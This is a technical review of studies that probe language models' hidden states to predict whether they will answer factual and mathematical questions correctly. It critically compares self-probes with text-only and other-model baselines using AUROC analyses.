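A sentence encoder handles unfamiliar wording better. It is a transformer trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors, so "Who wrote *Emma*?" and "Who is the author of *Emma*?" get nearby vectors. Seo and colleagues use an encoder with 22.7 million parameters and feed its vector into a small neural network, with layers of 100 and 30 units, that outputs the forecast. Their probe is a separate network of the same shape trained on LLaMA-3-8B's hidden states, which makes the comparison fairer.

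### What the text gives away

Text predictors work because a model's accuracy varies with features of the question text, most obviously its topic. ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, covers 31 topics, and LLaMA-3-8B gets most questions right on some topics and most wrong on others. A predictor that recognises the topic can therefore do well without detecting whether the model knows a particular fact. Seo and colleagues give the example of a model that is weak on history but knows about Abraham Lincoln. A predictor that relies on the topic would wrongly predict that the model will fail on questions about Lincoln.

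The type of question matters too. Random guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right but almost no open ones. Seo and colleagues report that LLaMA-3-8B correctly answered 73% of the yes/no questions and 40% of the numerical ones in Mintaka, a set of questions written by crowd workers. Models also tend to fail questions whose answers change over time, such as "How old is Barack Obama?", and a text predictor can easily identify these.

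Incomplete answer lists, like ParaRel's entry for Daniel Bernoulli, give a probe a more misleading shortcut than a model's weak topics do. SimpleQuestion includes the question "What is a TV action show?" and accepts only *Genji Tsushin Agedama*, so nearly every true answer counts as wrong. Weak topics can still help predict how the model will do on future questions about them, but a pattern of gaps in an answer list disappears once someone completes the list.

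### Subtracting the text predictor's score

Seo and colleagues call the text predictor's score the approximate question-side effect. They subtract it from the probe's score and treat the remainder as the contribution of model-specific information:

model-specific part ≈ score of probe on hidden states − score of text predictor

Both predictors are trained on 15 ParaRel topics and tested either on other questions from those topics or on questions from the remaining 16. The table gives AUROC multiplied by 100 and also includes predictors based on the model's confidence in its first answer token.

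| Predictor | 8B, same topics | 8B, new topics | 70B, same topics | 70B, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question embedding | 82.61 | 57.55 | 85.98 | 53.29 |
| Probe on hidden states | 88.76 | 70.34 | 89.88 | 68.66 |
| Probe minus embedding | 6.15 | 12.79 | 3.90 | 15.37 |
| Confidence, ordinary prompt | 71.03 | 59.51 | 70.87 | 59.92 |
| Confidence, one-word prompt | 69.23 | 73.12 | 73.45 | 74.51 |
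| Probe with one-word confidence | 88.95 | 76.09 | 89.82 | 70.84 |

(The paper prints 2.90 for the 70-billion-parameter model on familiar topics, but subtracting its own scores gives 3.90.)

On familiar topics, the probe scores 88.76 for LLaMA-3-8B. An encoder several hundred times smaller than LLaMA-3-8B, given only the question text, scores 82.61, which is 6.15 points lower. On new topics, the probe scores 70.34 and the encoder scores 57.55, a gap of 12.79 points.

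Seo and colleagues argue that high published scores on such datasets depend heavily on question-side shortcuts, and the ParaRel results support this well. They also argue that the probe relies more on model-specific information when shortcuts stop working, because the difference in AUROC roughly doubles. This doesn't follow, because AUROC isn't additive.

AUROC can't exceed 100, so the probe can beat the text predictor by at most 17.39 points on familiar topics, where the text predictor scores 82.61, and by at most 42.45 points on new topics, where it scores 57.55. The probe gains about 35% of the available points on familiar topics and 30% on new ones, so by this measure its advantage is slightly smaller on new topics.

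A simple statistical model gives a similar result. Suppose that question information and model-specific information each produce a score with a normal distribution, that the scores have the same spread for right and wrong answers, and that the two are independent once we know whether the answer is right. If the probe combines them in the best way, then

z(both)² = z(question)² + z(model)²

where z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to an AUROC, so that AUROC = Φ(z), with Φ the cumulative normal distribution. On familiar topics, the probe's z is 1.214 and the embedding's is 0.939. The model-specific part is then √(1.474 − 0.882) = 0.769, an AUROC of 0.78 on its own. On new topics, the same calculation gives 0.69. Nobody has checked these assumptions for ParaRel, but they show that the two pairs of scores are compatible with a model-specific signal that gets weaker on new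 topics while the difference doubles.

The method borrows from Shapley values, which divide a result among the factors that contributed to it. With two factors, a factor's Shapley value is the average of what it achieves alone and what it adds to the other. Seo and colleagues measure only what model-specific information adds to the question, because they cannot give the classifier that information by itself. When the two kinds of information overlap, this method attributes all of the shared contribution to the question.

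A weak encoder biases the result in the opposite direction. Seo and colleagues deliberately chose a small encoder so that it would hold little factual knowledge, and they assume that it still captures everything simple about the question. But it may not capture that Albert Einstein is better known than Pietro Mennea, which any competent reader can tell. If it misses how famous an entity is, subtracting its score leaves that information counted as model-specific, even though page views would supply it. With the much stronger text embedding that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used, the difference on TriviaQA would be negative. A probe on another large model's hidden states would pick up even more from the question text.

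If a text predictor is poor, subtracting its accuracy from the probe's overstates what the activations add. On new ParaRel topics, the probe is right 66.82% of the time and the embedding 55.09%, a difference of 11.73 points. But LLaMA-3-8B answers 60.45% of these questions correctly, so predicting that every answer will be correct beats the embedding by about five points. The probe beats that baseline by only 6.37 points.

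The difference in AUROC doesn't always rise on new topics either. When Seo and colleagues asked for a written explanation of an entity instead of a short answer, it fell from 15.28 points on familiar topics to 6.66 on new ones. Their results for Mintaka and for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, are harder to use because the paper's tables contradict one another.

Hewitt and colleagues proposed a better test, which measures what the hidden state adds to a predictor that already has the question embedding. Its result would still depend on the quality of the embedding.

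### Confidence in a one-word answer

Seo and colleagues also looked for a predictor that would rely less on the question. They add "You must answer in only one word" to the prompt, run the model up to its first answer token, and average the probabilities of the most likely candidates for that token. They use the training questions to choose how many candidates to average, up to 30. A high average means a few tokens have most of the probability.

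The one-word instruction matters because models tend to open an ordinary answer with "The" or the subject's name, which they can do confidently without knowing the answer. In 2,152 requests for an explanation, the most likely first token belonged to the subject's name 84.5% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 12.1% with the one-word prompt. For *Breaking Dawn*, the most likely first token with the one-word prompt was "Tw", the start of the series name "Twilight". The probability of that token is a better indication of what the model has retrieved than the probability of a token that repeats the subject's name.

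On familiar ParaRel topics, this single number does much worse than the probe, with an AUROC of 69.23 against 88.76. On new topics it does better, at 73.12 against 70.34, and its advantage is larger for the 70-billion-parameter model. Adding it to the probe's input raises the 8-billion-parameter model's AUROC on new topics from 70.34 to 76.09. The method can learn little about which topics are hard, because the number of candidates is the only thing it fits that affects AUROC.

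A method that uses first-token probabilities still depends on the target model's activations, because those probabilities are computed from the final hidden state. It also requires running the model on a different prompt, and it measures the model's confidence in a one-word answer that the user may never see.

A model's confidence may partly reflect the type of answer a question calls for. A question about which continent a country is in has only a few possible answers, so a model will often put a lot of probability on a few tokens even when it is guessing, whereas a question about someone's mother has thousands of possible answers. It is therefore doubtful that a single confidence score carries too little information to encode much about the question, as Seo and colleagues assume. They don't apply their subtraction to confidence scores, so it can't detect this effect. Confidence is also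 a poor substitute for a probe on longer answers. For written explanations, it reached 62.90 on familiar topics and 62.28 on new ones, compared with 84.68 and 68.55 for the probe.

### Margins over four prompt baselines

Kazei compares the probe with four logistic regressions on text features and counts only the probe's margin over the best of them. One uses the word weights, another uses the eight numbers, a third adds the question's field, such as science or cinema, and the fourth also adds a human judgement of difficulty. The results are in percentage points of accuracy, so they aren't directly comparable with the AUROC differences above.

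Kazei's benchmark, ConfabQA, sorts its 784 questions into well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the model's training cutoff. Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 62.2% of the questions about well-known facts, 33.3% of those about obscure facts, and 19.5% of those about events after the cutoff. Without the obscure group, a probe could score well just by detecting a recent year in the question. The table shows how accurately each predictor forecasts whether Qwen3-1.7B will answer correctly.

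| Predictor | All 784 questions | 296 before the cutoff | 153 obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common outcome | 70.0 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| Word weights | 76.7 | 79.7 | 75.2 |
| Eight text features | 77.3 | 81.1 | 83.0 |
| Text features and field | 77.9 | 81.1 | 81.1 |
| The same and difficulty label | 80.0 | 81.8 | 81.1 |
| Probe on hidden states | 82.4 | 84.8 | 80.5 |

Across all questions, the probe beats the majority baseline by 12.4 points but the best prompt baseline by only 2.4, a gap within the variation between test folds. On obscure questions, it scores 2.5 points lower than a baseline that uses eight numbers, such as the question's length and year. That baseline probably does well because the benchmark comes from 21 files of templated questions, so a question's length and punctuation can identify its template.

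The 2.4-point margin may understate what the hidden state adds in a practical system, which wouldn't have a human difficulty label for each new question. Without that label, the margin is 4.5 points. Labelling errors might also hide some of the hidden state's contribution. When Kazei used labels from the stricter grader with web search, the probe's margin over word weights rose from 6.0 to 9.8 points.

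The probe did better at telling refusals from wrong answers, beating the best text predictor by 7.4 points. So for Qwen3-1.7B, hidden states add more information about whether the model will decline to answer than about whether it will be right.

The probe beat the best text predictor by much more for Llama 3.2 3B than for Qwen3-1.7B. On PopQA, the margin was 24.9 points for Llama and 4.4 for Qwen. On TriviaQA, it was 21.3 for Llama and 9.6 for Qwen. Kazei averaged each margin over 30 samples, each with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers so that chance accuracy was 50%.

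Llama refused 63% of the PopQA questions, and the recall labels counted refusals as failures. Kazei therefore repeated the comparison on attempted answers only:

| Dataset and model | Questions per outcome | Best text predictor | Probe | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 355 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 3.3 |
| PopQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 102 | 61.6 | 82.4 | 20.8 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 400 | 60.0 | 69.4 | 9.4 |
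| TriviaQA, Llama 3.2 3B | 179 | 56.5 | 74.2 | 17.7 |

Most of the margin remains, so Llama's probe isn't only detecting refusals. Kazei concludes that Llama's hidden states contain much richer information about correctness. But on PopQA, the two models' probes are only 3 points apart, while their text predictors are 14 points apart. So the margins differ mostly because the text predictor does so badly for Llama.

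One possible reason is that the text predictor had far fewer questions to learn from for Llama. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B had about as many questions as Llama in the comparison that included refusals (129 and 131 per outcome), yet its margin was only 5.8 points. Llama's refusals might also remove the questions that are easiest to recognise as hard, leaving text features with less to predict. On TriviaQA, Llama's probe beats Qwen's by a clearer 5 points, so the hidden states may also contribute to the difference.

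As Kazei describes them, the text predictors also don't use page views on PopQA, although Mallen and colleagues built that dataset to show that popularity predicts recall. Word weights can't measure how famous a name is if it wasn't in the training questions, so some of Llama's 21 to 25 points might come from recognising popular entities.

### Does the probe carry over to other datasets?

Kazei then trained each probe on one of the three datasets and tested it on the other two without refitting. The figures are now margins over always predicting the more common outcome. Llama's average margin fell from 18.9 points within a dataset to 15.2 across datasets, about 81% of its original size. Gemma 2 2B's fell from 13.1 to −7.0, and Qwen3-1.7B's from 8.7 to −1.2.

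Gemma's result shows that a high score on familiar questions can mislead. Its average within-dataset margin was respectable, but the probe trained on ConfabQA was right only 38.3% of the time on PopQA, where always predicting failure would have been right 80.2% of the time. A badly placed cut-off may partly explain this, as it did for Ministral 8B on city questions.

Llama's 81% and the 21 to 25 points by which it beat the text predictors have different baselines, so the 81% isn't a share of those points. The 81% may also depend more on refusals than those margins do. On ConfabQA, Llama answered about 240 questions correctly and refused at least 475, so the vast majority of its failures there were refusals. A probe that detects upcoming refusals could transfer well between ConfabQA and PopQA without distinguishing facts Llama will state correctly from ones it will get wrong. Removing refusals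 before the transfer test would settle this.

Kazei suggests that Llama's training is responsible, because its developers taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently but wrongly. The comparison with Qwen3-4B makes size an unlikely explanation, but Llama and Qwen differ in many other ways. All the models have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and the work is a single-author preprint.

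### An unconvincing test of states against questions

In *FACTCHECKMATE*, Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) claim that their classifier relies on the model's hidden states and not on the difficulty or type of the question. It is a small neural network that takes the hidden states of the question's tokens, combined into one vector, and predicts whether the model's answer will be wrong. For Llama-2-7B, its predictions were correct 71.8% of the time on Natural Questions and 72.9% on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions.

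To test the claim, Alnuhait and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on Llama-2-7B's word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. This classifier was 52.3% accurate on MedMCQA. They conclude that question difficulty doesn't contribute to the original classifier's success.

This only shows that the model's layers make useful information easier to extract. A word embedding depends only on its own token, so a classifier trained on these vectors is very poor at extracting information from a whole question. Its performance also depends on how the vectors are combined. Alnuhait and colleagues allow the average, the maximum or just the last token. The average loses word order. If the classifier uses only the last token and every question ends with a question mark, its input is always the same and it can't do better than a constant forecast.

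A trained sentence encoder would be a much better control. Seo and colleagues found that one small encoder predicted LLaMA-3-8B's correctness with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.83 on the six datasets they examined. None of those datasets was MedMCQA, and correctness on medical questions may be unusually hard to predict from text, as *HARISSA*'s result on MedQA suggests. A near-chance result on one medical dataset doesn't rule out text shortcuts on the other three datasets that Alnuhait and colleagues used.

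The result on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, is the most suspicious of those. For Llama-2-7B, the classifier was right 91.9% of the time with the full question and 91.7% without its last three tokens. Alnuhait and colleagues turned these multiple-choice questions into open ones and required an exact match with the correct option. Without the options, a question such as "Which of the following is true?" is almost impossible to answer with an exact match, and it is easy to recognise from its wording. The models also share one test set, which is unlikely to have equal numbers of right and wrong answers for each of them. A majority-class baseline for each model would be a better comparison than the paper's 50%.

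### Question features in a reasoning task

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports a stricter test, though not on factual recall. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is looped, meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Given some facts and rules, it must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The probe reads the hidden states for the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, in cases where the model hasn't yet stated an answer.

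At first the probe looked excellent. It reached an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the tokens written so far. But those probabilities say little about how hard the question is. Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions and gave the baseline six facts about each question: its length, the number of steps in the proof, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option was correct. (A real forecaster wouldn't know the correct option, but it is a fair control because the hidden states contain it.)

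| Predictor on the new questions | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of them together | 0.734 |

The question features predict recall almost as well as the hidden states, but combining the two still improves the forecast by 0.053, so they don't seem to carry exactly the same information. The evidence for the improvement is weak. Its 95% interval runs from −0.006 to 0.109, and whether the interval included zero depended on how the software broke ties when dividing the questions into groups.

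The comparison depended on how the features were compressed, which could also affect other studies. Kirin originally compressed the hidden states and the surface features together before fitting the combined predictor. Because the hidden states supplied 24,576 numbers and there were only a handful of surface features, the surface features kept almost no weight, and the "combined" predictor was effectively a probe on hidden states alone. Compressing only the hidden states fixed this. On the first set of questions, prompt length and proof depth alone then reached 0.686, and adding the hidden states to a baseline that included those two features gained 0.073 instead of 0.243.

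Question difficulty doesn't fully explain the probe's scores. Kirin compared pairs of sampled answers to the same question, one right and one wrong. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. But word weights fitted to the prompt and the first 48 tokens did so in 75%, so this signal was also present in the text of the reasoning.

This test isn't possible for a probe that reads the end of the prompt, because every sampled answer to a question starts from the same hidden state. In this task, Kirin found that adding that state to the token probabilities and question features raised the AUROC from 0.681 to 0.709. The gain is small, but it comes from a logic task, where difficulty depends mostly on the structure of the problem. Recalling a fact may leave a stronger signal in the hidden state.

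### Reading the finished answer

Once the model has answered, a probe should be compared with predictions from the text of both the question and the answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports that ten features of the visible answer match or beat hidden-state probes when both are tested on new data. It also reports that rough automatic labels can create an apparent signal in the hidden states that persists when the probe is tested on another dataset. Success on a new dataset is therefore weaker evidence if the labels in both datasets have the same faults.

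Those ten features don't exist before the model answers, so this doesn't show that text predicts correctness as well as probes do at that point. But a high AUROC from states at the end of an answer isn't evidence that the model's activations indicated beforehand whether the answer would be right.

Villuri and colleagues also describe a case in which a probe clearly beats the text controls. Qwen3-0.6B had to say whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered yes to all 1,200 questions, half of which had an invalid conclusion, so its answer was correct exactly when the conclusion was valid. A probe on the model's hidden states predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.964 on logical structures absent from the probe's training data, compared with 0.759 for a measure of word overlap and 0.642 for a text encoder. Most of the information was also available in the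 model's output probabilities, since the gap between its scores for "yes" and "no" predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.887.

Even so, a probe on a different model, Phi-3.5, reached 0.990 on the same questions, so both probes were mostly detecting whether the conclusion was valid, not anything specific to Qwen. The text encoder was too weak to detect validity.

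## One model's activations compared with another model's

A probe may outperform a text encoder simply because the encoder represents questions poorly. Another large language model is a much stronger baseline, because its training text probably overlaps heavily with the target model's.

An external probe uses such a model's hidden states to predict the target's recall. To forecast whether Qwen will answer a question correctly, for example, researchers run Llama on the question, take Llama's hidden state at the last token, and train a probe on Qwen's recall labels:

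p = f(h(q; M))

Here q is the question and M is the model that supplies the hidden state h. In a self-probe, M is the target. In an external probe, M is a different model, but the labels still come from the target. If the external probe predicts just as well, the prediction doesn't require information found only in the target's activations.

### Learning from other models' successes and failures

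Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalized Correctness Models* that language models have little special access to their own correctness. Their predictors are whole language models instead of small probes. Each predictor reads a question and the target model's name, then answers "yes" or "no" to whether the target will answer correctly. The probability it assigns to "yes" is the forecast. The researchers train each predictor on about 10,000 of the target's recall labels using LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a model. When predictor and target start as the same model, the predictor can use any information in its own activations about what it knows.

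The table shows AUROCs on MMLU for predictors that saw only the question and the target's name.

| Target | Predictor is the same model | Predictor is another model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.730 | 0.737 (Llama 3.1 8B) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.728 | 0.703 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, separate run | 0.719 | 0.751 (Qwen3-8B) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.756 | 0.714 (Qwen2.5-7B) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.732 (Llama 3 70B) |
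| Llama 3 70B | 0.747 | 0.753 (Qwen2.5-72B) |

In only three of the six rows, a model's own activations predicted its recall better than the other model's activations did. Single rows can mislead because some models' activations are better predictors whichever model is the target. For example, Qwen3-8B's activations predict better than Qwen2.5-7B's in both of their rows. Averaging the two rows for each pair removes most of this effect, since each model then counts once as a predictor and once as a target in both columns. After averaging, self-prediction is better in all three pairs, by 0.009, 0.005 and 0.013, but these advantages are about as small as the difference between the two runs of Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself (0.730 and 0.719).

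Xiao and colleagues put more weight on accuracy, where the differences look even smaller. Llama 3.1 8B forecast its own results with 69.4% accuracy, and Qwen2.5-7B forecast them with 69.0%. But always forecasting success would be right about 66% of the time, because Llama answers about that share of MMLU questions correctly. Gemma 3 27B answers 78.8% correctly, and the three models that forecast its results, including Gemma itself, were right 78.4% to 79.1% of the time. If no predictor does noticeably better than a constant forecast, their similar accuracies are weak evidence about self-knowledge.

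Their second experiment gives better evidence that much of what predicts recall is common to many models. They trained one predictor, based on Qwen3-8B, on the results of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B. From the question alone, it predicted Llama's results with an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.735 for the same kind of predictor trained only on Llama's results. The other seven models' results therefore helped to predict Llama's, probably because eight results per question are a better guide to its difficulty than one.

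Some of the gain may come from more training, since the pooled predictor took eight times as many training steps as each single-model predictor. In a version where the predictors could also read Llama's answer, the pooled predictor led by 0.890 to 0.857 after one pass through its data. When Xiao and colleagues trained both predictors until neither improved further, the lead shrank from 0.033 to 0.018, with scores of 0.912 and 0.894.

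Giving the pooled predictor the target's name made surprisingly little difference. Given the question and the option the target had chosen, it reached an AUROC of 0.852 with the name and 0.847 without it. It also worked for Phi-3-mini, whose record was not in its training data, with an AUROC of 0.876 compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on that record. In that test the predictor's input included the whole answer, which it could check against facts it had learned itself, so the result does not show how well it would forecast Phi-3-mini's recall in advance.

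Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that self-prediction has at most a small advantage on MMLU as a whole when the forecast is made before the answer. But MMLU mixes factual recall with reasoning, so the average could hide an advantage that exists only on some questions.

### Self-probes and external probes on five datasets

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, looked for such a hidden advantage. Their target models were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which are similar in size. They also used each model's hidden states as input to external probes for the other two. Other external probes took their input from Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which turns text into vectors and does not answer questions. It is about the size of the target models, so it should represent questions far better than the small sentence encoder that Seo and colleagues used.

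Three of the datasets test factual recall, with 4,000 questions from Mintaka and 10,000 each from TriviaQA and HotpotQA. HotpotQA normally comes with documents, but Ashuach and colleagues left them out so that the models had to answer from memory. The other two test mathematics, with 10,000 competition problems from MATH and about 1,000 grade-school word problems from GSM1K.

They took the hidden state at the last question token from every fifth layer and trained a logistic regression on each. They repeated the experiments with a neural network with one layer of 100 units. They divided each dataset into ten parts and predicted each part with a probe trained on the other nine. The recall labels came from greedy answers, and a factual answer counted as correct if it contained any accepted alias of the right answer.

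Ashuach and colleagues describe a hidden state as having two components:

h ≈ z_public ⊕ z_private

The public component holds question information. The private component holds model-specific information, for instance whether the model has managed to retrieve the fact. They can't observe either component directly, so they measure what they call the premium gap:

premium gap = AUROC of self-probe − AUROC of best external probe

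On all questions, self-probes had little or no advantage over probes on other models. They did slightly better than probes on the embedding model for factual questions, and no better for mathematics. Only Gemma's self-probe clearly outperformed probes on the other language models for factual questions. But Gemma's hidden states also predicted Llama's and Qwen's recall especially well. Gemma's representations of questions may therefore just be more informative, which would help probes on them predict any model's recall, including Gemma's own.

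### How agreement can hide an advantage

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the external probes did well because the models tend to recall the same facts. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and about 75% of the mathematics questions.

This lets an external probe predict the target's recall indirectly. Suppose Llama's hidden state indicates that Llama has retrieved an answer. A probe trained on Llama's hidden states to predict Gemma's results will learn to treat this as a sign that Gemma will succeed too, and will usually be right. The probe might then match the accuracy of Gemma's self-probe, even if both models' hidden states contain private information about their own recall.

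They therefore compared the probes on disagreement subsets, which contain the questions that one model in a pair answered correctly and the other incorrectly. Gemma and Llama disagreed on 1,588 TriviaQA questions. The pairs that include Qwen 2.5 disagreed on 2,238 and 2,320.

An advantage on these questions has little effect on the overall AUROC because AUROC compares pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and few of those pairs fall entirely within the disagreement subset. Suppose the target answers 6,000 of 10,000 questions correctly, and the 2,000 disagreements include 1,200 of its correct answers and 800 of its errors. AUROC then compares 6,000 × 4,000 = 24 million pairs, of which only 1,200 × 800 = 960,000, or 4%, have both answers in the subset. If a self-probe's AUROC on these pairs is 0.08 higher and everything else stays the same, its overall AUROC rises by about 0.003. It could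 gain more by also improving on the 32% of pairs with one answer inside the subset and one outside, but the external probe can often order those correctly from the questions' general difficulty.

### A gap for facts but not for mathematics

The table shows the premium gap on TriviaQA from an extended experiment that added Qwen 3 32B as both a target and a source for external probes. Asterisks mark differences that were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

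| Target | All questions, average over layers | Disagreements, average over layers | All questions, best layer | Disagreements, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018* | +0.034* | +0.031* | +0.081* |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.000 | +0.018* | −0.007 | +0.030* |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015* | −0.005 | +0.039* |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022* | +0.001 | +0.012 |

(The paper prints these results in two tables, both captioned "Averaged over all layers". Its text describes them as layer-averaged and best-layer results respectively, so the second caption is presumably a mistake. The text also claims a significant advantage for Qwen 3 32B on TriviaQA in both versions, but the best-layer table doesn't mark one.)

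Only Gemma has a clear gap on the full set of questions. On disagreements, all eight differences favor the self-probe, and seven are significant. The pattern is the same on HotpotQA, where all four models have significant gaps on disagreements. These gaps range from 0.015 to 0.025 averaged over layers and from 0.031 to 0.045 at the best layer.

The evidence from Mintaka is weaker. In the original experiment, without Qwen 3 32B, the gap on disagreements was significant for all three models on all three factual datasets, with both kinds of probe. After Qwen 3 32B was added as an external source, the only gap on Mintaka that remained significant was Llama's layer-averaged one. Qwen 3 32B had almost no gap on Mintaka. Using a larger external model can evidently reduce the gap.

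Ashuach and colleagues summarise the advantage on facts as about 5%, which is easy to misread as 0.05 in AUROC. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that the self-probe closes:

share closed = (self − external) / (1 − external)

If the external probe scores 0.50 and the self-probe 0.534, for example, the share is 0.034 / 0.50, or 6.8%.

The self-probe has to beat the best of several external probes, which is a demanding standard because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. But the significance tests are probably too lenient, because they treat results from the ten parts of the data as independent, even though the probes for different parts share most of their training questions.

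For factual questions, the gap on disagreements was about zero or slightly negative in the early layers. It became reliably positive from around layer 10 to 15 (25% to 40% of the way through the probed layers) and grew in later layers. Ashuach and colleagues think this is because the model retrieves facts from its own memory gradually over successive layers, as in Geva and colleagues' account of recall.

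Self-probes had no such advantage in mathematics. On MATH disagreements, the layer-averaged gap ranged from −0.011 to −0.004 across the four models, and the best-layer gap from −0.007 to +0.011. Each pair of the three smaller models had more than 2,500 disagreements, so this is good evidence that any advantage in mathematics is very small.

On GSM1K, the external probes seemed to do much better, with best-layer gaps of −0.145, −0.090 and −0.096 for the three smaller models. But each pair of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 problems, so each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04 or more. Choosing the best external probe from several models and layers also inflates its score, especially when the sample is this small. The GSM1K results show no self-probe advantage, but they are weak evidence that another model's hidden states are better.

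Ashuach and colleagues conclude that success in mathematics depends on the problem's structure, which any model can detect, whereas factual recall depends on what each model has stored. Timing could also explain the difference. The models answered factual questions in at most 32 tokens but could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning for a mathematics problem. At the end of the question, a model may be close to retrieving a fact but still be hundreds of steps away from the result of a calculation. Its hidden state can't be used to predict a mistake halfway through the calculation if nothing has yet determined whether the mistake will happen. Testing the models on mathematics problems that they must answer immediately would help to separate these explanations.

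Much of the probes' signal came from familiarity with the things mentioned in the question. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, in the form "This text discusses [A], [B], and [C]", and trained new probes on the target's hidden states for this text. The new probes retained 54% of the original probe's AUROC above 0.5 on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA and 74% on HotpotQA. They retained 76% on MATH, probably because words like "eigenvalue" reveal the topic. On GSM1K the AUROC fell to about 0.49, since a term like "savings account" doesn't indicate how hard the problem is.

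These results cover all questions, so they don't show whether the familiarity is private to one model. A famous name, for example, is familiar to every model. The results do help explain why KEEN can predict a model's average accuracy on an entity without seeing a question.

### Does the gap measure private knowledge?

On questions where the models disagree, the probe trained on the target's hidden states outperforms the external probe. Ashuach and colleagues infer that the target's hidden states contain information about its recall that external models lack. But selecting questions on which the models disagree also puts the external probe at a disadvantage.

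As an extreme example, suppose Gemma and Llama agree on 800 of 1,000 questions, and a probe on Llama's hidden states detects perfectly whether Llama will be right but nothing else. The probe also predicts Gemma's results correctly 80% of the time. On the 200 disagreements it is always wrong, because Gemma fails whenever Llama succeeds and succeeds whenever Llama fails. It therefore ranks all of Gemma's failures on those questions above all of its successes, which gives an AUROC of 0. Random scores would reach 0.5 on the same questions and appear to have a premium gap of 0.5, even though they contain no information about Gemma.

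Ashuach and colleagues recognized part of this problem. They trained the probes on all questions because an external probe trained only on disagreements could learn to invert its own model's success signal. But an external probe trained on all questions learns to rely on that signal, which is right about 80% of the time, and is then tested only on questions where the signal is wrong. The gap could therefore reflect both a real advantage for the self-probe and a disadvantage that the test creates for the external one.

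The paper reports the difference in AUROC between the two probes and the share of the external probe's distance from 1 that this difference closes. Dividing the first figure by the second gives that distance. For Gemma, it is 0.034 / 0.068 = 0.50, so the external probe scores 0.50 and the self-probe 0.534. The table gives the scores calculated this way for TriviaQA disagreements. These scores are uncertain by roughly 0.02 because the published figures are rounded.

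| Target | External, average over layers | Self, average over layers | External, best layer | Self, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

When two models disagree about a fact, the target's own hidden states predict poorly whether the target is right. Averaged over layers, Llama's self-probe performs at about chance and has an advantage only because the external probe does slightly worse. The best-layer results for Gemma and Qwen 2.5 are more convincing, because their self-probes beat both chance and the external probes.

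However, a self-probe that scores at chance could still contain private information, because information about the question can be misleading when the models disagree. Suppose Llama's success depends almost entirely on how famous an entity is, while Gemma's depends on it less. The disagreements will then include many famous entities that Gemma got wrong and obscure ones that it got right. A probe that predicts Gemma will do better on famous entities is right in general but ranks these cases in the wrong order.

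The MATH results suggest that something like this happens. By the same calculation, Llama's layer-averaged self-probe scores only about 0.4 on MATH disagreements, and the external probe scores about the same. Since a probe on a model's own hidden states can score below chance on a subset chosen this way, a score of 0.5 does not reliably show that a probe has no information.

In an appendix, Ashuach and colleagues consider whether the gap arises only because disagreements are harder questions. They argue that harder questions would hurt both types of probe equally, but the external probes got much worse while the self-probes kept their advantage.

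This understates how much the self-probes lost. Judging from the layer-averaged scores for Gemma on TriviaQA, the self-probe fell from about 0.75 on all questions to 0.53 on disagreements, and the external probe fell from about 0.73 to 0.50. Both lost more than 0.2, and their losses differed by only 0.016. The argument also doesn't rule out the penalty, which would make the external probe lose more even if the self-probe had no private information.

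The pattern across layers is also ambiguous, because two effects could widen the gap between the probes with depth. If private information about recall builds up in later layers, it does so in both models. The target's self-probe should then improve, while the external probe should rely more on a signal that is wrong whenever the two models disagree.

The absence of a gap in mathematics is more informative because it shows that selecting disagreements doesn't automatically give the self-probe an advantage. The penalty may still depend on a private success signal in the external model, and there may be no such signal for either probe to use before reasoning begins. If so, the contrast between facts and mathematics is evidence that models encode something private about factual recall, although the size of the gap is not a clean measure of it.

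Using the embedding model for comparison could reduce the penalty. It produces no answers, so it has no successes and failures of its own to contradict the target's. If Gemma's self-probe beat a probe on the embedding model on the questions where Gemma and Llama disagree, the advantage could not come from Llama's misleading signal. However, the gaps in the extended experiment compare each self-probe with the best other language model, and Ashuach and colleagues' specific comments on the embedding model concern all questions rather than just the disagreements. The embedding model's small deficit on facts across all questions is consistent with private information in the target, but it could also mean that the embedding model is worse at recognising well-known entities. The embedding model isn't completely neutral either, because its developers built it from a Qwen3 language model.

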